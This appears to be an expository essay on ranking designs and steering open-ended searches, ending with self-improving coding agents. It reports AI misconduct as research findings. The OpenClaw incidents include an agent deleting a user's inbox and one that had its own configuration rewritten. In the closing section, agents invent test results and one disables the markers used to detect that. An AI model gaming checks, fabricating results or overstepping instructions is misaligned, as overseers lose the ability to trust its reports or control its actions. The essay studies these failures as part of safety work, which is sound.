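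Okasha's example of a rule with enough information is the Bayesian one, which ranks theories by multiplying how plausible each one was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. Both numbers are probabilities, so neither can be rescaled freely. But many other rules also satisfy Arrow's conditions once scores are comparable, and Sen's approach doesn't determine which to use. Okasha notes that solving Arrow's problem this way therefore brings back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no neutral way to pick one.

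Okasha's argument has drawn several replies, and Okasha has answered two critics, Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga. One objection is that the rule shouldn't have to work for every possible combination of rankings. A theory's simplicity is fixed, unlike a voter's preferences, so the criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees that the theorem is due to a lack of information but denies that the information is missing from the rule's inputs. This seems at least partly right, since the independence condition makes the rule ignore much of the information in the rankings. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a shared set of verdicts for all criteria. If "good" for accuracy counts the same as "good" for simplicity, the criteria can be compared without precise numbers, but someone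 still has to decide that the two verdicts are equivalent.

Gordienko and colleagues develop the first objection for AI tests. Suppose one can arrange the models in a line, perhaps by size, so that each measure peaks at one point and falls away on both sides. Speed might peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end. Majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking if the number of measures is odd. On MMLU, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

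That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six measures were slightly different ways to score accuracy and most of the comparisons involved only three to five models. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 81 per cent. So majority voting works best when the measures agree and a vote is least needed.

If the majorities form a circle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 of 80 other datasets. On another 21, a single model beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a useful shortlist. So people can often choose a model even when no full ranking exists.

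### Neither better, worse nor equal

P led Q when the first test had less than 60 per cent of the weight. Suppose sensible people's views on the right weight range from 50 to 70 per cent. They will disagree about which design is better, but that doesn't show that P and Q are equally good.

P and Q can't be equally good. Suppose an improved version of P, called P+, scores 11 and 41, so that it dominates P. If P and Q were equal, P+ would also have to be better than Q. But P+ has a higher weighted score than Q only if the first test gets less than 64 per cent of the weight, and some of the sensible people give it more, so P+ isn't better than Q.

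Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and usually illustrate it with careers or works of art. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't choose if the law firm offers an extra £50 a year. If the careers had been equally good, the extra £50 would have made law the better choice. Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

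One answer is that they are incomparable, which Joseph Raz defended in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, neither design is better and they aren't equal, so there is no further way to compare them. Ruth Chang raised a serious objection using a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that runs from a terrible painter to Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than the terrible painter. If Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, then somewhere in the series a tiny improvement in painting makes the comparison with Mozart impossible, and it is hard to believe that such a small change could do that.

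Chang concludes that they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Two things on a par are roughly similar in value, but a small improvement to one needn't make it better than the other. Her argument may fail because her series of painters resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. In the same way, a series of small changes may make two comparable things incomparable, even if no single change seems to.

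In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome argues that the puzzle about the heap explains the whole problem, because "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some versions of P are definitely better than Q, some are definitely worse, and for those in between there is no definite answer. Chang replies that an arbitrary ruling can fully settle a borderline case of baldness, but someone who chose between law and music that way would feel that she had not yet answered the question that troubled her.

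The example of P and Q fits all three views, because each can explain why the sensible people's weights cover a range. Broome takes the range to be where the word "better" is vague, and Raz takes it to be where comparison fails. On all three views, no single score can fully measure how good each design is, and a search can end up with a worse design than it had before. This happens if the search replaces P+ with Q because Q isn't definitely worse, and then replaces Q with P for the same reason, since P is worse than P+ on both tests.

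### Could "better than" itself run in a circle?

So far, the circles have come from combining criteria or voters. Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012) argues that "better than" may fail to be transitive even when someone takes everything into account. A slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse than two years of terrible pain, and a still milder pain that lasts several times longer again seems worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is as mild as a mosquito bite but lasts for an unimaginably long life. Each pain seems worse than the one before, yet most people don't think the last is worse than the first.

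Temkin's explanation is that what matters may depend on which two options are being compared. The choice between two pains depends on duration if they are about equally intense, but on intensity if one is agony and the other an itch. Something similar could happen with designs. Suppose each new version of a program that diagnoses diseases is twice as fast as the last but one percentage point less accurate. Each change might seem worthwhile, but after sixty of them the program would be too inaccurate to help patients.

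Broome presses the strongest objection, that transitivity is part of what a comparative means. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann must be taller than Carol. In the same way, if "better" means "having more goodness", a circle of judgements must contain a mistake, even if nobody can say where. Temkin can answer that he doubts goodness comes in amounts, as height does, and that the objection assumes it.

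For the diagnostic program, the objection seems right. Once a doctor says how much accuracy a given saving of time is worth, we can tell at which version the trade stops being worthwhile. Eventually the program is faster than anyone needs, and doubling its speed again is worth almost nothing. The series of pains is harder to assess, because people may be unable to judge how bad an itch would be over millions of years. Temkin's case therefore gives some reason to doubt that betterness is always transitive, but more reason to distrust a long chain of small comparisons when nobody has compared the first item with the last.

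### Progress away from problems

At the end of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn compares scientific progress with Darwinian evolution. Science develops from its beginnings, but he sees no need to suppose that it is heading towards a complete and true account of nature. In a later postscript, he adds that newer theories are generally better than older ones at solving puzzles. One can therefore recognise progress by looking back at the problems people used to have.

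Judging a new theory against its predecessor requires no fixed goal. It works well when the new theory solves every problem the old one solved and at least one more, because the new theory then dominates the old one on the list of known problems. But new theories often fail to explain something that their predecessors explained. Chemists once explained why metals resemble each other by saying that they all contain phlogiston, a substance released in burning. When they abandoned phlogiston, they lost that explanation and for a long time had nothing to replace it. The change counts as progress only if the problems solved are given more weight than the one reopened, and supporters of rival theories may disagree about the weights.

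### One scale for every agent

The most ambitious attempt to fix the weights once and for all comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

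The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can do only one thing and describing the rules of chess takes a fairly long program. An agent that can learn simple patterns anywhere would score higher. Because each agent's score is a single number that doesn't depend on other agents, the ranking can't contain a circle, and adding a new agent can't change the order of the old ones.

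Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes it hard to build a practical test. A definition can be useful even if people can only approximate it, so the more serious problem is where the weights come from.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose agent P earns the full reward in a first environment and nothing in a second, while Q does the opposite. On one machine, the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so P gets 1/8 and Q gets 1/32. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and Q scores higher. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, just as it depended on the choice of scale in the example of the two tests.

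Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Intelligence* says that the choice of machine can alter the order of agents, but that the effect should be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They take any behaviour that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing, and imagine an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then weight this environment far more heavily than the rest. Under such weights, the chosen behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, the ideal agent that has the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the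 minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

If every computable environment counts as a criterion, then provably no agent Pareto-dominates any other. Roughly, for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. Pareto dominance is therefore useful only after someone has narrowed the list of criteria.

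A defender of universal intelligence can fairly reply that nobody would choose such contrived weights. The result doesn't show that sensible choices of machine would lead to very different ratings of real agents. But the defender must then say which machines are sensible, and Leike and Hutter see no answer to that yet.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason to doubt the weighting is that people often care most about complicated environments. If a hospital takes a thousand bits more to describe than a simple guessing game, the game gets 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight, so an agent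 could fail in every hospital with almost no effect on its score.

Giving every environment the same weight wouldn't help. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Even with a finite number, equal weights make all search methods perform equally well on average, as David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their 1997 no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose there may be a prize behind the left door, the right door, both or neither. Averaged over these four possibilities, someone who opens the left door first finds a prize on the first try half the time, and so does someone who opens the right door first. The same is true of every method that never checks the same place twice, including methods that use what they have already found to decide where to look next.

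Some methods can still be better than others in practice. Nearly all of the possibilities in such an average have no pattern, so what a search has found in one place doesn't help predict what it will find in the next. The real world has patterns, and a method that uses them can do better than one that doesn't. But anyone who calls a method better in general is relying on a view about which problems are likely or important, even if they haven't stated it.

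### When "better" makes sense

A claim that one design is better than another is clear enough to check if it specifies what the design is for, which criteria count, and how much weight each one gets. Someone can also give a range of weights and call one design better only if it scores higher overall at every weight in the range.

With two criteria, she could let the weight on the first be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. One design then leads at every weight only if it is ahead on both criteria, which is nearly the same as Pareto dominance. If she fixes a single weight, every pair is ranked or tied. A range between these extremes ranks more pairs than dominance does and requires less agreement on the weight than an average does. For example, if she can narrow the weight on P and Q's first test to between 40 and 55 per cent, P is better, but a range of 50 to 70 per cent gives no verdict because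 neither design leads at every weight.

Such verdicts can't form a circle as long as the range of weights stays the same, because if A leads B and B leads C at every weight in the range, then A leads C at every weight too. If the weights change between comparisons, a circle is possible. A search that uses a weight of 50 per cent this week and 70 per cent next week will replace Q with P and then P with Q, recording an improvement each time.

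## How can a search without a target be steered?

A designer who can't say in advance which designs would be better can still influence what a search produces. She chooses where it starts, how it changes designs, which designs may reproduce, what counts as different and which problems the designs have to solve. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to judge which new problems are interesting enough to work on.

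### Starting points and small changes

Varying the starting point of a search doesn't always produce varied results. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random numbers and a text prompt into an image. Choosing random numbers that were far apart raised the average difference between the images only from 0.405 to 0.412, on a scale based on human judgements of similarity. A search that rewarded differences in the images themselves reached 0.517.

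In other searches, chance may matter more than how the search starts. To find out, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, making several copies of it, and letting each copy continue with different random choices. If the copies end up with similar designs, their shared history largely determined the outcome, and a designer could hope to control it from the beginning. If the copies diverge, the designer would have to keep intervening.

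Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and they produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads failed to control it and damaged the ecosystem. Breeders choose the parents in every generation, whereas people who release toads intervene once and then have little control over what follows. This suggests that repeated selection works better than a single intervention, although breeders also know what they want, and an open-ended search has no such target.

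The designer can also limit how much each change alters a design. Hughes and colleagues point out that POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with walkers, changes each course only slightly, so a course's ancestry is a good guide to its features. That makes the next course fairly predictable, though many small changes can still add up to a large one.

### A minimum that every design must meet

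A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test for reproduction. In Brant and Stanley's 2017 method, mazes evolve alongside the robots that navigate them. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. Passing by a wide margin brings no advantage, so very different designs can survive together.

A test that candidates must pass before they can reproduce can remove useless novelty. In Lehman and Stanley's open maze, for example, letting only robots inside the maze reproduce would have kept novelty search out of the empty space around it.

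The criterion is difficult to set at the right level. A nearly empty maze and any robot that can cross it both pass, so the criterion alone creates no pressure for mazes or robots to become more sophisticated. A stricter criterion may exclude stepping stones. For example, evolution would never have produced eyes if only animals that could see had reproduced.

### Choosing the problems

Designs adapt to the problems they face, so a designer can also steer a search by choosing which environments to supply. AlphaGo trained only on Go, and Hughes and colleagues argue that the game's rules kept its search manageable. They also argue that people find its strategies novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. A narrow set of problems eventually runs out, as POET's terrains would, but most problems in a very broad set are impossible or pointless.

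One way to choose from a broad supply of problems is to prefer those on which the agent could still improve. Some methods measure this by regret, the gap between the best result so far and the average result. But regret can stay high even when there is nothing to learn. If the task is to guess a coin toss, with one point for a correct guess, the best result is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the gap remains however long the agent trains.

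Learning progress, which measures how much the agent's success rate has changed recently, avoids this problem. However, an agent can also make progress on pointless tasks, such as arranging cutlery in one slightly different pattern after another. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, added a language model to filter out such tasks. Their method works as follows:

1. The program regularly tests the agent and keeps two averages of its success rate on each task, one that responds quickly to new results and one that responds slowly.
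2. It gives each task a weight based on the gap between the two averages. A large gap in either direction means that the agent is learning the task or forgetting it.
3. A language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of choosing each task for training.

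Suppose that collecting three pieces of wood has a weight of 0.5, collecting four has 0.3, and making a stone pickaxe has 0.2. If the language model classifies both wood tasks as boring, their weights fall to 0.0005 and 0.0003. The pickaxe task then gets 0.2 ÷ 0.2008, or 99.6 per cent, of the training.

### What OMNI's experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions in a small grid of rooms. AI2-THOR is a kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, so GPT-4 also had to propose the tasks and write code to check whether the agent had completed them.

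| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

These are medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60 per cent in AI2-THOR. In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall even though it hardly trained on the boring ones, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood can go on to collect more. In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but only to 8 out of 1,364.

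In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as an oracle that Zhang and colleagues built to identify the interesting tasks. But in Crafter they had also decided which tasks were boring, and it is easy to see that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six. The language model also worked as a filter when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones. These results are good evidence that a language model can recognise repetition, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a stepping stone that looks unpromising, which Lehman and Stanley thought people couldn't do.

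The kitchen result is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues could test each method only on tasks that method had sampled. The random tasks were often long and odd, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. GPT-4, which received a list of what the agent could and couldn't do, suggested tasks like picking up a knife. OMNI's agent learned more tasks partly because its tasks were easier.

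### Writing new environments

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the environments as well. The system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a task at random from an archive of solved and failed tasks, and finds the most similar ones.
2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five attempts to fix it.
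4. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the new task uninteresting, the system discards it.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most similar solved task.
6. If the agent passes the success check, the task enters the archive as solved. Otherwise the language model revises the environment, and after several failures the task enters the archive as failed.

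In one run, after agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. When an agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Agents in this run solved 16 tasks and failed 6.

To see which parts mattered, Faldor and colleagues tested the system without its archive and, separately, without any requests or checks for interesting tasks. They placed each version's tasks on a map by description and code, and counted the squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled more squares than either reduced version. But they ran each version only three times, and by chance alone, all three runs of a given version would beat all three of another one time in 20. These runs also skipped the training and assumed that agents could solve every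 task.

In five further runs with training, Faldor and colleagues counted the tasks that agents had solved and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system scored higher, and its count kept rising until the runs ended. But the full system had already used a language model to select interesting tasks, so this measure favours it. The 50 participants in a study also agreed with the success check only 72.7 per cent of the time. The map is better evidence that asking for interesting tasks makes a search more varied, because it doesn't depend on a model's ratings.

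### Learning what people see as different

A designer can also influence a search through the features in which it counts novelty. People may find it hard to list the features that make pictures different, but easy to say which of two pictures is more like a third. Ding and colleagues use such answers to learn features for MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best design in each cell of a map. If someone says that picture 1 is more like picture 2 than picture 3, the program adjusts the features to reduce

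loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

Here D is the distance between two pictures according to the features, and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero once picture 3 is at least 3 units from picture 1. The program keeps asking during the search because features learned from early, poor designs may not describe later ones well.

In a test with a simulated robot arm, Ding and colleagues added up the quality of the best designs across the map and scaled the total to 100. The search scored 72.5 with features that the program kept updating, 54.5 with features it learned only at the start, and 74.8 with features the researchers had defined. These scores count every design the search found. With the updated features, the final archive scored only 56.4, so the search had found many good designs and then discarded them.

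No person answered questions during these searches. For the robot arm, a computer calculated the answers from the arm's position, so the experiment shows that the method can recover features that somebody already knows. For images, the answers came from a model trained on human judgements. When people judged the resulting images, 58.4 per cent preferred the more varied set and 31.9 per cent preferred Stable Diffusion's ordinary output. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and reports that features learned from feedback match what people want better than features derived from the data alone.

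For texts, a designer can name the features and have a language model assess them. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) evolved stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote new stories based on earlier ones. Another rated their quality and placed them on a map with two axes, one from romance to horror and the other from happy to tragic endings. The method filled more of the map with good stories than searches without a map did, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the ratings. The map needed bands of uneven width, because equal steps in the model's ratings didn't correspond to equal differences for a reader.

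### How a search can exploit its judge

A language model's judgement that a task is interesting is a proxy for whether the task is worthwhile. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed tasks are worthwhile, and the model accepts 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It will accept 9 worthwhile tasks and about 50 others. If accepted tasks then serve as examples for new proposals, the kinds of task the model wrongly accepts will become more common.

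The risk depends on how the search uses the judging model's output. In the Crafter experiment, the list of tasks was fixed, so no task could change in a way that exploited the model's errors. OMNI-EPIC keeps writing new tasks until one passes, which creates more chances for the judging model to make a mistake. The risk is greatest if developers train the task-writing model to produce tasks that pass. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to go wrong once a search optimises against it, and Sheth and colleagues warn that the results may be novel but misleading or repetitive.

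Some judges are easier to exploit than others. Bradley and colleagues found more exploitation when they scored texts with a pre-trained surrogate model than when they used a general-purpose language model. Keeping the judge out of training also helps. In OMNI-EPIC, the agent trains on the reward and never on the success check, so it can't learn to exploit the check directly. But the check decides which tasks enter the archive as solved, so over many rounds the search may still favour tasks with checks that are easy to pass.

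Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting the judge with new human ratings during the search, although its verdicts before and after a correction may not be comparable. Another safeguard is to measure success separately. In the 2026 experiment on sycophancy and power seeking, the surprise filter only selected which proposals went ahead, and their scores depended on how well they worked. A surprising but useless idea could therefore waste an experiment without counting as a success.

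### Does control reduce creativity?

Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension between creativity and control. They imagine one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency decides what they work on and may share. The open society would make more progress, but its discoveries might include better weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk, or whether that is possible.

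Sheth and colleagues say that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximised, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but don't derive it from their definitions. Taken literally, it seems too strong, because a new system that starts out worse than necessary on all three could improve on all of them at once. Control can even increase novelty, as when OMNI-EPIC's requests for interesting tasks made its tasks more varied.

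The tension is more plausible when a dangerous design is also a stepping stone to a valuable one. Knowing how a virus spreads, for example, can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A designer who blocks that research gives up the vaccine too. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, where mistakes can do serious harm.

### Safety judgements that expire

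Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safety judgement made at one time may not hold for what the search produces later. In their definition, an observer at time t uses the designs so far to estimate how much harm each future design will do. A design is acceptably safe if its expected harm doesn't exceed a threshold. The judgement fails to hold if one future design meets this standard and a later one doesn't.

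For example, suppose a search designs household robots and the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of injury. In January, an inspector estimates a risk of 0.2 per cent for the March robot and 3 per cent for the December robot. She can approve the March robot, but that approval shouldn't cover the December one.

In this example, the inspector already expects the December robot to be too dangerous, because the definition uses her January estimates for both robots. It would be worse if she also estimated 0.2 per cent for the December robot and was wrong. The formal condition doesn't cover that case, but Sheth and colleagues' discussion of unpredictability makes it the most worrying one. An open-ended search keeps producing designs that are harder to predict from what she knew in January, so she has less reason to trust her estimates of their harm.

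A design can be hard to predict and still be harmless. A search for new melodies, for example, could surprise listeners for years without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel condition, about whether designs match human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their argument therefore shows only that safety judgements can expire, but that is still a good reason to put an end date on an approval and inspect again.

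Hughes and colleagues, writing two years earlier, offer some hope that inspectors can keep up. If a system is open-ended for human observers, seeing more of its designs makes any given later design easier to predict. They suggest building systems that explain their products or aim to teach people about them. But people may be able to predict a design without knowing what it will do. For example, a chemist may foresee roughly which molecule a search will propose next without knowing whether it is poisonous.

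Hughes and colleagues treat human understanding of what a system produces as necessary for guiding its search, but not sufficient. They write that even with this understanding, directing the system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness is an open problem. They also want the system to alert people to unexpected and possibly important designs, since nobody can inspect everything.

### Can a constraint cover designs nobody foresaw?

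A designer who can't specify what she wants may still be able to specify what she doesn't want. For example, a rule that no program may connect to the internet can be applied to programs that nobody has imagined yet, without anyone needing to understand them, just as a bridge's weight limit applies to vehicles that nobody has built.

Other constraints require a judgement about each design. If no program may deceive its users, somebody has to decide what counts as deception in a new kind of program. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could make such judgements in complex domains. But the model's judgement would be another proxy, and the search might find deceptive programs that the model approves. The pressure to exploit this proxy may be weaker than with an objective, because a program gains nothing by doing more than passing.

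Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping a search close to behaviour that people know to be safe. If every design must stay within a distance ε of a fixed set of safe designs, the limit is permanent, but the search may eventually run out of designs that are noticeably new. If each design only has to stay within ε of its predecessor, the limit becomes

distance from the start after n steps ≤ n × ε

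With ε = 1, a search can move 100 units from its first design in a hundred steps, although no single step is large. Complexity can build up in the same way if the limit is on how much more complex each design may be than the last. Such limits only slow the search down, but this may give inspectors time to keep up.

A constraint can also fail because the system loses or changes it. Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a type of AI agent. In one, an agent with access to a user's email had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

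These agents weren't fully open-ended searches, and two incidents don't show how common such failures are. But in both cases, the instructions were stored where the agent could lose or edit them. A separate program that blocked any deletion the user hadn't confirmed would have protected the inbox even if the agent forgot its instructions.

Even a separate check may break the constraint it is testing if the only way to find out whether a controller will damage a robot is to run it. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose starting with a simple version, in which a novelty search collects as many robot behaviours as it can without ever testing one that hits a wall. Running designs in a simulator first helps, but a design that is safe there may fail in the real world if the simulator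 leaves something out.

Isolating a search limits what it can do directly, but not what people do with its output. A search without internet access can't release a computer virus, but it can design one, and anyone who obtains the design can release it. To prevent that, someone would have to inspect each design before it leaves the isolated system, and recognise a virus that may not look like any earlier one.

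## How do self-improving systems decide that a successor is better?

A system that rewrites itself produces a possible successor, a changed copy of its own code, and then adopts it, discards it or stores both versions. This choice matters more than in most searches because whichever version the system keeps will write the next change, so a bad choice can also make later changes worse.

Most of these systems are coding agents. A language model only produces text, so a coding agent combines it with a program that shows it files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In the experiments described here, researchers kept the model fixed and let the agent rewrite the surrounding program. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one family of such agents as inspired by the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove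 that the change is worthwhile. Existing agents rely on weaker evidence, such as test scores or a language model's reading of the code.

### A proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine whose initial software has two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also contains axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the rewards it can receive. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

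u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last time step, and E means the expected value. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite immediately leads to higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
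4. Otherwise, it goes on to other rewrites and other proofs.

The condition in step 2 is strict because a machine that leaves its software alone can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes its software and 110 if it makes a certain rewrite now. If it could expect 120 by searching a little longer, it cannot validly prove that rewriting now is better, so it will wait. A search that accepts any improvement would have made the rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial method of searching for proofs.

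The machine will miss some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and some of these may be about the value of a rewrite. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans couldn't do much about such rewrites either. But people often adopt improvements without a proof, as when a programmer tries a new tool for a month and keeps it if she gets more done.

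Proofs about future rewards are difficult in practice because they need an accurate description of whatever produces those rewards. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly useful tool that runs software tests. Whether it helps a coding agent depends on the language model's training and on the tasks, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. To prove that the tool helps, someone would need axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of parameters will react to it, and nobody has such axioms. A proof from approximate axioms would show only that the tool helps in the world they describe.

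### Test scores and an archive

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
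3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, together with its score.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score only affects how likely it is to become a parent itself. The chance is proportional to

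weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

The researchers used SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the initial agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some of the difference between the two Polyglot results is to be expected,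 because an agent with the highest of many noisy scores was probably a little lucky, or suited those 50 tasks particularly well.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
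| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because every later agent inherited a bad change. Always building on the best agent worked much better, but not as well as giving every agent some chance of being built on. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

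The version in which the initial agent makes all the changes gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so roughly a third of the full system's progress depended on improved agents making better changes. There is also more direct evidence that their changes were better, since 51.3 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the other version. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a full run cost about $22,000 and a run of either of the first two reduced versions about $10,000.

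Zhang and colleagues' main assumption, which they state openly, is that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because changing its own code is a programming task. But self-improvement also requires deciding what to change, and in this system a separate model did that by following fixed instructions. The scores therefore indicate how well an agent carries out an improvement, but not how well it would choose one.

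The system also relies on benchmark scores reflecting general ability. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the initial agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot beat the initial agent by only about one percentage point when both agents used either of two other models. Some changes were evidently useful in general, while others mainly helped the model they had evolved with.

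### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its agents. When the language model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. The invented result could be a report that all the tests had passed when none had run.

To detect this, the agent's software added special markers to its record whenever a tool actually ran. If the model wrote these markers itself, the scoring program counted this as an imitation of a tool call. Agents that produced no imitations scored higher, and they earned further points for using real tools, up to a maximum of 2.

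One agent scored 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers, although the instructions prohibited changing them. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Another agent made changes that did reduce the problem, such as deleting invented results from the text, but it scored lower, at 1.67.

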